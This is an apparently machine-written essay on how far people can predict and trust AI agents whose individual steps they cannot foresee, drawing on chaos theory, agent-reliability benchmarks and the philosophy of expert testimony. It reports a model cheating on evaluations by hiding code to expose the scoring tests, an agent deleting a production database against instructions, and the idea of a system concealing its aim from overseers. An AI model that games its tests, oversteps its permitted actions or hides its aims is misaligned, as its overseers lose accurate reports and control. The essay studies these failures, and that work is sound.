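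Someone forecasting the ball's path measures once, and her error multiplies from then on. Someone playing the flippers measures again each time the ball comes down, and catching it wipes out the error that has built up. How well she can control the ball therefore depends on how much the uncertainty grows between one chance to act and the next, and hardly at all on how long the game lasts. If she can act after two bounces, the uncertainty has grown 25-fold, and an error of a tenth of a millimetre is still only a quarter of a centimetre. If she has to wait for 12, the error is so large that her measurement is useless.

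The limit on forecasting also depends on the player's habits, not just on the machine. A skilled player keeps the ball where she can control it, so her game is easier to predict than a beginner's on the same board. Her score can therefore be fairly predictable even though most of the board is not, but she gives up whatever points the chaotic parts would have brought her. AI Impacts mentions that some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and guesses that the designers were trying to put some chaos back.

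### Do long horizons cancel the advantage of skill?

Running a company may be more like bouncing between the discs than like playing chess. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman take roughly this view in their late 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, where they argue against the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own will outwit humanity. They accept for the sake of argument that such systems will exist and will process information far better than people do, but they doubt that this would help the systems much over a horizon of years.

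They call a goal short-term if people can evaluate the result on its own merits. A bridge has to stand for decades, but designing one counts as short-term, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman's central claim is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. Their model is the weather, where elaborate computer forecasts beat simple ones for days or weeks ahead. Further out, a simple rule of thumb, such as quoting the average for the time of year, does just as well. Anyone can follow a simple rule, so beyond that point extra skill gives no advantage. They claim that small differences at the start have large effects later in economies and politics, but not that either meets the strict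 mathematical definition of chaos.

They then imagine two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser suggests decisions, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains each by its effect on something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive pursues a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, can be explained only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly and would see no benefit until the end. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would work in the real world, which is much less predictable than chess. They expect that people with AI engineers and advisers could compete with an AI that plans for the long term.

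Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Those who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and those who became doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leading a large organisation, its leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

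This is weak evidence. As several readers replied, a chief executive also needs experience, charisma and a lot of luck, and people who have several rare qualities at once are seldom extreme in any one of them. So the average could come out like this even if intelligence were a large advantage at every level. The scores also aren't evidence about abilities far outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman have another reason for doubt, which is that planning over years would be hard for an AI system to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end, and every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of getting a useful reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, a learner gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program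 can also go back to an earlier position and try another move, whereas a company can't go back a year and try another decision. Long-term skill is therefore hard to learn by trial and error, but there are other ways to acquire it. One reader pointed out that language models learn only to predict the next word, and still pick up a reasonable grasp of how the world changes over long periods.

The most relevant reply came from a reader who thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. In a chaotic system with a limited range of states, such as a ball shut in among bumpers, the starting point eventually stops mattering, and the chance of finding the ball in any given place is the same wherever it began. Wealth and technology have no such limits, or at least humanity is nowhere near them. They have kept growing for a long time without settling down, so an early advantage need not disappear. In an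 invented example, a company that grows 1% faster per quarter than an equally large rival will be 49% bigger after ten years, even if nobody can forecast what the tenth year will look like.

Barak answered that the future splits into a predictable part and a chaotic part. Growth belongs to the predictable part, but a fairly simple rule captures it, and the rest is noise. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so in the long run simple ones do about as well. The reader found this argument suspect without a rigorous version, and replied that the world contains processes at many speeds and that the slow ones set the conditions for the fast ones. A planner could start with the slow processes and work backwards to what she should do today.

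Others questioned whether an AI would need elaborate long-term plans to win, since it could make simple short-term plans in areas where it is better than people, such as breaking into computers. A commenter under Barak and Edelman's essay said that a single long-range strategy beyond human reach would be enough, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. Another objected to treating scientists as short-term workers. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was not at all obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

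Barak and Edelman's argument is convincing for plans that depend on a distant forecast. If a decision pays off only when rivals respond in a particular way five years from now, better calculation soon stops helping, as it does after the twelfth bounce. An overseer should be suspicious of any system or person that claims to have worked out such a plan in detail.

Barak and Edelman haven't shown that the same is true of steering. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C through a month of weather that no meteorologist could have forecast. A system that makes slightly better use of each quarter's news can build up a lead without foreseeing much, like the player who wins 55% of her games. Barak and Edelman could accept this, since they expect AI to be extremely useful for short-term work. They would answer that people can use short-term AI too. But whether people with that help would keep pace is a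 question about competition, which can't be settled by pointing to chaos.

The reply about growth shows only that unpredictability need not erase a lead. The world's wealth has grown for centuries without anyone directing it, and even if you can confidently forecast that the economy will be larger in 30 years, you can't infer who will own it or what it will produce. An overseer usually wants to know whether a system will reach one particular goal, and she can't learn that from a general upward trend.

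### What a predictable outcome requires

An overseer who can't foresee a system's decisions has good grounds for predicting their outcome when:

- she knows what the system is aiming at;
- the system has enough skill to get there against the obstacles and opponents it will meet;
- it finds out how things stand soon enough to do something about them;
- its mistakes leave it in a position to recover;
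- its actions can move the result by more than the disturbances do.

The passenger on the way to the airport needs to believe that his friend wants to get him there and drives well enough to do it. His arrival also depends on conditions that are easy to take for granted in a car: the driver can see the road, a wrong turn adds only a few minutes, and the steering works. On black ice the steering doesn't work, so the passenger should be much less sure of arriving, even though his friend is as willing and competent as ever.

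All of these are matters of degree. A chess game has a clear aim, which the rules define, and very good feedback, since both players see the whole board before every move. But a blunder may be beyond repair, and the opponent limits how far a player can steer the game. A company's ten-year strategy does worse in nearly every respect. The company may not learn whether a product will sell until years after deciding to develop it, and it can't go on to correct a mistake that bankrupts it.

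When one of these conditions is weak, another can sometimes make up for it. Pinball players who can't predict how the ball will bounce off the bumpers use their skill to keep it away from them. A manager who fears an irreversible mistake can try a new product in one town first, so that she gets feedback earlier and loses less if it fails.

If overseers are wrong about a system's aim, no other feature of the system makes up for the error. A thermostat above a radiator will keep the air there at 20°C and leave the rest of the room cold. It will produce this wrong result very reliably, because its feedback is prompt, its mistakes are easy to repair, and it controls the boiler completely. If the owner adds an electric heater to help, the thermostat will turn the boiler down as soon as the extra warmth reaches it. Unlike a thermostat, a more capable system might also be able to conceal its aim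 from its overseers.

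## How reliable are present AI agents over long tasks?

Deep Blue's team could not foresee its moves, but they had reason to expect that the moves would lead towards a win. People who give a long job to an AI agent can't foresee its steps either. Most present agents run on a language model, with other software that lets the model issue a command, read the result and choose the next command until it signals that the job is finished. Two runs of the same agent on the same job seldom follow the same steps, and quite often they end differently.

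### When every step has to hold

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, it will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. Someone who watched only a few steps would think the agent was nearly perfect.

Now suppose that the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting mistake, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. It completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time and the 500 steps about 61% of the time.

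Feedback provides this benefit only when the agent can detect and undo its mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If there were no backup, later care could not restore the data.

Agents can now do longer tasks, and one of the main reasons seems to be that they correct their mistakes better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced its measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper attributes the improvement mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

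*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how weaker agents perform as a job gets longer. In one test, the agent had to follow a hidden chain to its end. It could learn where each link led only by inspecting it, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. The table shows how often four of the nine models succeeded.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
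| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If the risk per link were constant, doubling a chain's length would square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B would then have succeeded on 76% of the 16-link chains, but its actual rate was 13%. In Mittal's long runs across all the tests, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Part of this decline may be mechanical. In a test of tracking account balances, for example, one wrong balance could make the later ones wrong too.

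Mittal also shortened the record of earlier steps that the models could see, which engineers often do to save money. With the shorter record, success fell faster as the task grew longer. An agent that can't see what it has already done has less information to help it correct its mistakes.

These measurements are more useful than the paper's projections. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and multiplies it out to a 42% chance of success over eight steps and 24% over 100. But 0.61⁸ is only about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero, so the projections do not follow from the stated formula. The models are also old, and some results are noisy, with one small model doing better with 16 links than with four. The study shows how quickly agents fail when they can't repair their mistakes, but not how far the best agents of 2026 can get.

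### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR compares agents with people. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each agent the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

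where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is a measure of difficulty. An agent with a horizon of two hours doesn't work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

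The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR couldn't be more exact because its tasks don't reliably measure longer horizons.

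To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and the best agents now fail few of its tasks. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined another source of error, uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Horizons doubled at nearly the same rate in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The growth is therefore well established, but the figure for any one model is only a rough guide.

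METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

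Cheating can also inflate a horizon. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. In chess, satisfying the scorer is nearly the same as winning, but in programming it can be very different from completing the task, and an agent may reliably satisfy the scorer without doing what was asked.

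### Longer jobs at a working company

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they come with full instructions and a program can score the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own research. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% by October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

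Naam argues from data of this kind, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, while METR's horizon for the leading models is 12 hours or more. Some of this gap may exist because the two companies' figures measure task length differently. METR counts a task as two hours long if a new employee or a freelancer could do it in that time, and someone who knew the project would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a task that takes them three hours might be much longer on METR's scale. It's hard to say how much of the gap this explains.

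Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than in forecasts based on METR's chart. The success rates for fixed task lengths look better. In October, the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months.

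An overseer also has to find out which attempts failed, which isn't always obvious. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work can look finished but contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

### Does every hour carry the same risk?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how agents' success falls with the length of a task. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time, however far it has got. Its success rate then has a *half-life*, like a radioactive substance:

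*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the same calculation as for the 100 steps, with minutes in place of steps. If it described agents correctly, an overseer could calculate an agent's success rate on tasks of any length from its 50% horizon alone. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes.

The published figures don't fit this model very well. METR originally measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the model predicts 80% success at 44 minutes. METR's 80% figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) pointed out at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. For Claude Mythos Preview, the model predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours, but METR's figure was 3 hours 6 minutes.

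OpenAI's research tasks provide another test. If the risk of failure is constant over time, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the shorter tasks, so they should have completed about 21% of those that were twice as long, but they completed 35%. In March, they completed 13% of the longer tasks, when a constant risk would have meant about 5%.

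In all these cases, success rates fall more slowly with task length than the half-life model implies, so the model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. You would expect this if some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same risk of failure per hour, it would succeed on only 7% of eight-hour tasks, but with this mixture it succeeds on 29%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

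METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that some tasks carry much more risk of failure per minute than others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had carried the same risk per minute, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% to 7% of these tasks, rather than on two thirds of them.

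So the half-life model could still be right about individual tasks, each with its own half-life. Mittal's results count against even that version, at least for weaker models, because the risk of failure rose as the run went on.

The 25-minute figure for GPT-5 is also fragile. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. In that range, a small change in an agent's success rate shifts its estimated time horizon by many minutes. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's research tasks are above that range, so this isn't a reason to dismiss them.

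Many overseers would want to know the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish that figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extrapolation can't replace measurement, because the answer depends on the model used. Extending METR's curve through its two figures for GPT-5 gives about half a minute, while the half-life model gives two minutes.

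### The same task, five times over

Rabanser and colleagues measured how steady agents are by running each task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent has to change bookings or issue refunds for an airline's customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

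They also turned off the setting that randomizes a model's output, where the model allowed it. Small differences remained, for instance in how busy servers round numbers, and these were enough to make runs diverge.

One study scored how consistent an agent's results were on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures only whether the runs give the same result. All 15 models had low scores, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

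Rabanser and colleagues separately scored the agents' actions in two ways. One score compares how often each type of action occurs across runs, and the other compares the order of the actions. Agents were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order. A programming agent might read files, edit them, and write and run tests every time, but write the tests first in one run and last in another.

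This variation in order is not necessarily a fault. The friend driving to the airport could take a different road every week and still arrive on time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent which tries different paths may cope better with obstacles, although its work is harder to audit, and they suggest leaving the consistency of actions out of the score for open-ended work. By default, however, it makes up a ninth of the overall reliability score, so an agent that always succeeded by different routes would lose marks.

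Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The low scores for outcomes show that results are inconsistent, which the small overall improvement alone wouldn't prove because of how the overall score is built. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one kind of agent software for each, and Rabanser and colleagues say other software might give different results.

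When the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time, most agents coped well. But many were sensitive to changes in the wording of an instruction, even when its meaning stayed the same. This is probably because a failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, while an agent that misreads its instructions gets no such message.

An unsteady agent would be easier to use if it could tell when it had failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task, and found that average confidence has come closer to the average success rate in recent models. That doesn't necessarily help to find the failures, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence every time is right on average, but its reports don't help identify the 30% of tasks that failed. Agents have generally become better at telling their successes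 from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where a few of the latest models have got worse.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that scatter

If you ask a model the same multiple-choice question 30 times, it may give the same wrong answer every time, or it may give a different answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of failure with a formula from statistics:

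error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

The paper examines how very capable AI systems will fail. Failures from consistently pursuing the wrong goal would show up as bias, while failures that differ each time would show up as variance and look more like industrial accidents.

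The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-related situations. In each setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

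Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question to check whether difficulty explained the greater incoherence of longer runs. The runs with longer reasoning than usual were still much more incoherent, although about as accurate on average.

Long reasoning does not necessarily cause the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong.

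Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that added size helped them learn the right target more than it helped them move towards it consistently.

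A model can be more reliable than another even if variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has an error of 20, of which 6 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 5, of which 3 is variance. The share rises from 30% to 60%, but the variance itself halves. The tasks also limit what the study can show about goals. Hägele and colleagues believe that training did not reward the wrong thing in these tasks, and they expect bias to dominate in tasks where training does. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to read the hidden tests suggest that such cases occur.

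When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for questions, but an agent that has issued a refund can't average it with 31 other attempts, so it has to catch its mistakes along the way.

### How much of this is skill?

Vinge's principle says that an overseer can't foresee all the decisions of a more skilful agent. Agents are unpredictable partly for this reason and partly because they make mistakes, and repeated runs help to tell the two apart. Two runs of the same model on the same task draw on the same skill. If one succeeds and the other fails, superior skill can't be the reason. (A good poker player varies her play on purpose so that opponents can't read her, but the agents in these tests had no such opponent.)

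The variation in outcomes that Rabanser and colleagues found is therefore error, and the agent would be more useful without it. Varying the order of actions is mostly harmless when the result stays the same, because many jobs can be done in several equally good orders, but it isn't a sign of skill, since an agent could vary the order at random.

A skilled agent finds solutions that its overseer would not have thought of and that work every time. Comparing the agent's runs with each other can't measure this skill. That requires comparing its decisions with the overseer's predictions, as researchers have done for chess.

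GPT-5 always completed a third of the tasks, always failed another third because it lacked the skill or knowledge, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. The comparison with Deep Blue holds quite well for the first group, because an overseer could rely on the result without following the steps. She could also predict the failures in the second group. But it is hard to tell which group a new task belongs to, because its length is only a rough guide and the agent's own confidence may not be much better.

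## What justifies trusting an outcome that nobody can check step by step?

People who believe a doctor's diagnosis without having studied medicine depend on work they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that such beliefs can be rational because a layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for holding them.

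These reasons are unusual because they concern the expert rather than the disease. A patient who finds out that her doctor has studied her scan carefully learns that he probably knows what he is talking about, but the scan is no better evidence of a tumour than it was before. Hardwig therefore holds that a chain of people who rely on one another must end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig thinks this holds even if the layman could never understand the expert's reasons. The layman can raise an objection, but he has to let the expert decide whether it is a good one. He may reasonably refuse to defer if he suspects that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments directly.

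Experts, like laymen, often have to take other people's word. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years between them collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) criticises Hardwig's claim that a layman has no evidence. The physics paper suggests a problem with that claim, since if a colleague's word is never evidence, most of the 99 authors had little evidence for their own result.

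No single person could have checked that whole experiment, but each part had someone who could check it. Overseers of a system that outperforms everyone can't count on having such people.

### What a novice can find out about an expert

Hardwig's layman seems to have little to go on. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful, and describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree:

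- how well each expert answers the other's arguments;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what qualified judges think of them, including the judges who awarded their credentials;
- whether either has an interest in the answer;
- how often each has been right before.

A novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert has a reply to every point and the other has none. Goldman counts this as a sign of expertise, but warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression. The sign is even weaker for a language model, which can reply fluently even when it has no good answer.

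Agreement among experts is worth something only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert X says that a hypothesis H is true, and a second expert Y agrees. Goldman measures the strength of their joint evidence by multiplying two ratios:

P(X says H | H) / P(X says H | not H) × P(Y agrees | X says H, H) / P(Y agrees | X says H, not H)

If you start out undecided and each expert is right 80% of the time, X's opinion raises your confidence in H to 80%. If Y formed her opinion separately, her agreement raises it to about 94%. But if Y repeats whatever X says, the second ratio is 1, so your confidence stays at 80%, even though Y is as reliable as X.

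An overseer who asks a second copy of an AI model to confirm the first copy's answer should expect only a partial check, because the second copy may avoid a chance slip but will repeat any mistake the model always makes.

Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company's report on the safety of its own AI system deserves similar caution.

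A novice's best evidence for trusting an expert may be the expert's past success, because anyone may later be able to check claims that only experts can assess today. Only a specialist can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Past success helps an overseer judge an AI system only if she can eventually see whether its outcomes were good.

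### Relying on a system and trusting it

A commuter relies on a train because it usually comes on time, but he trusts a friend to drive him to work because she has promised to. He will be annoyed if either doesn't come, and if it's the friend, he may also feel that she has let him down.

The distinction matters when something unforeseen happens. A committed friend whose car breaks down will ring the person waiting or send a taxi. The train's punctuality last month doesn't show that anyone will do the same when a tree falls on the line. Evidence that a friend is committed therefore supports predictions about new situations, as long as the friend is also competent.

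Whether an AI system can earn this kind of trust depends on what commitment involves. If commitment requires being able to make a promise and answer for breaking it, present AI systems probably don't qualify, and an overseer can only rely on them, though she might still trust the people who built them. If commitment only requires that a system keep pursuing an aim despite obstacles, an AI system could earn trust. Deep Blue was committed to winning in this sense. To trust a system on this basis, the overseer would need evidence of its aim, but many different aims could produce good results under familiar conditions.

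A narrower kind of trust is trust in what somebody says. According to *Epistemic Authority, Testimony and the Transmission of Knowledge* (2012), trusting a speaker means granting her authority on the point, so that her opinion replaces your own reasons instead of adding to them. An overseer could trust an AI system's answers in this way without supposing that the system had promised anything. On Hardwig's view, the overseer would still need good reasons to believe that the system had good reasons for its answers.

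### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

Some philosophers think reliability is enough to justify trust. According to Goldman's *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applies this to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. On this view, researchers may believe a simulation's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time, just as a person may believe that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is a reliable process.

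*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this position, which Durán calls *computational reliabilism*, to machine learning. The rival view, transparency, is that a result is justified when someone can show how the program's inner workings produced it. For example, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A supporter of transparency would trace the links between genes, diseases and drugs that led to this choice. Durán would ask how people specified, coded, tested and maintained the system.

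He compares this with the way scientists came to rely on microscopes, which they built according to the laws of optics and knew how to use. A community of trained observers could also accept or reject what any one of them reported seeing. For algorithms, he groups the signs of reliability under technical performance, scientific practice and acceptance by a competent community. He also insists that reliability is a tendency to give true results over a suitable range of cases, not merely a good record.

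Durán's main example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 ID photos, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions. The program scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang gave the photos random labels and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán denies that the program, however accurate, justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal because of his face.

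A reliabilist has to answer that accuracy on these photos doesn't establish accuracy elsewhere, because a program that is right 95% of the time otherwise seems to meet his standard. Suppose the program correctly sorted 95% of the criminals and 95% of the non-criminals. About 40% of the people in the photos were criminals, so about 93% of those it labelled as criminals would be criminals. In a town where one person in 100 is a criminal, only about 16% would be. The program may also have picked up a difference in how the two groups' photos were obtained, which wouldn't help it identify criminals on the street.

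Durán thinks transparency doesn't help here, because citing the functions that produced an answer can't show that the answer is true. He seems right about that, but knowing how a system works can still undermine reliance on it, even where that knowledge couldn't justify relying on it. People who learn that the program relies on the curve of the mouth, for example, have an excellent reason to doubt it. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that someone who favours explanations could argue this way.

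The same knowledge can reveal that a good result depends on an accident. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which a search program designed an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who only measured the output would have thought the design worked, but it would presumably have failed in a room with no computers.

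Some of Durán's signs of reliability are weaker for a system that surpasses its overseers. People can still measure its performance and inspect how its makers built and tested it. But trained observers can't accept or reject its individual decisions the way they can a report from a microscope.

### Are the people affected owed reasons?

Suppose a bank uses an opaque system that predicts very accurately who will repay a loan, and the bank refuses an applicant. She may want to know why so that she can correct an error in her file or change something before she applies again. Even if she could do neither, she may feel that the bank owes her an explanation because it is making decisions about her life.

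A reliabilist can reply that whether the bank is justified in believing she won't repay depends on how reliable the system is, while what the bank owes her is a separate question of fairness. He can add that a more explainable but less accurate system would wrongly refuse more people. Patients take drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and few would switch from an effective drug to a worse one because it was better understood.

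But a patient agrees to take the drug and expects to benefit from it. The applicant accepted no such bargain, and if the system is wrong about her, its success with other people is no consolation. The reliabilist might offer her other kinds of reasons, such as how the bank tested the system, how often it is wrong about people like her, and how she can appeal. But an appeal does her little good if the person who hears it can't tell a good decision from a bad one.

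The objection is strongest when a decision affects someone who never accepted the risk. It hardly applies to chess, where a strange move harms nobody outside the game. It also doesn't show that the outcome is unpredictable. An overseer could be justified in expecting a system to do well overall and still have no right to impose its decisions on others without explanation.

### A patient and her surgeon

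People who are comfortable relying on AI systems often compare it to having surgery without understanding the operation. A patient under anaesthetic can't predict, judge or direct any of the surgeon's decisions, but she has a good deal to go on besides the surgeon's results.

A surgeon's teachers already know how to operate, so they can watch her work, correct each step, and take over when necessary. When an AI system surpasses all human judges, its examiners can check only its work on easier tasks and its final results. Deep Blue's developers were in this position when they evaluated its play.

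The surgeon's colleagues can also judge her work as she operates. A nurse or a second surgeon may see her reach for the wrong blood vessel and speak up. A patient referred to a cardiologist can ask other physicians about him, as Hardwig suggests. An AI system whose decisions no human can judge has no human peers to check it. Other AI systems might serve as peers, but the overseer would need reasons to believe them too, and to think that they don't share the first system's errors.

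The law gives a surgeon a reason to be careful, because she can lose a lawsuit or her licence. An AI system has no licence or savings to lose. Its maker may be liable, and so has a reason to test it thoroughly. But liability for a bad decision usually requires showing that the decision was bad. If nobody can show that, the law can respond only to bad outcomes, and perhaps to careless testing.

The patient also knows a lot about her surgeon because both are human. She can assume that the surgeon would stop if the building caught fire and understands that she wants to wake up afterwards, though no examination tests either. The surgeon's weaknesses, such as tiredness and pride, are familiar too. An AI system could be brilliant at operating but lack some common sense that nobody thought to test. Rewording a request can also change how present AI agents carry it out, which few people would worry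 about with a surgeon.

The AI system also has advantages in this comparison. Engineers can run it through thousands of simulated operations, repeat an operation with a single detail changed, keep a complete log of its actions and examine its internal workings, none of which anyone can do with a surgeon. How much this helps depends on how closely the simulations resemble real patients.

A patient who trusts her surgeon is relying largely on other people's ability to check the surgeon's work. When an AI system surpasses everyone, nobody can check its work in this way, so its overseers have to look for reasons to trust it in its results or its design.

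### Approving a design without knowing its actions

Soares and Fallenstein think that testing and intuition are not enough when a mistake could be catastrophic. They want to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why that system should solve it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess as a branching tree of moves and replies that a machine could search. Soares and Fallenstein write that it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess program's shortcuts without that idea.

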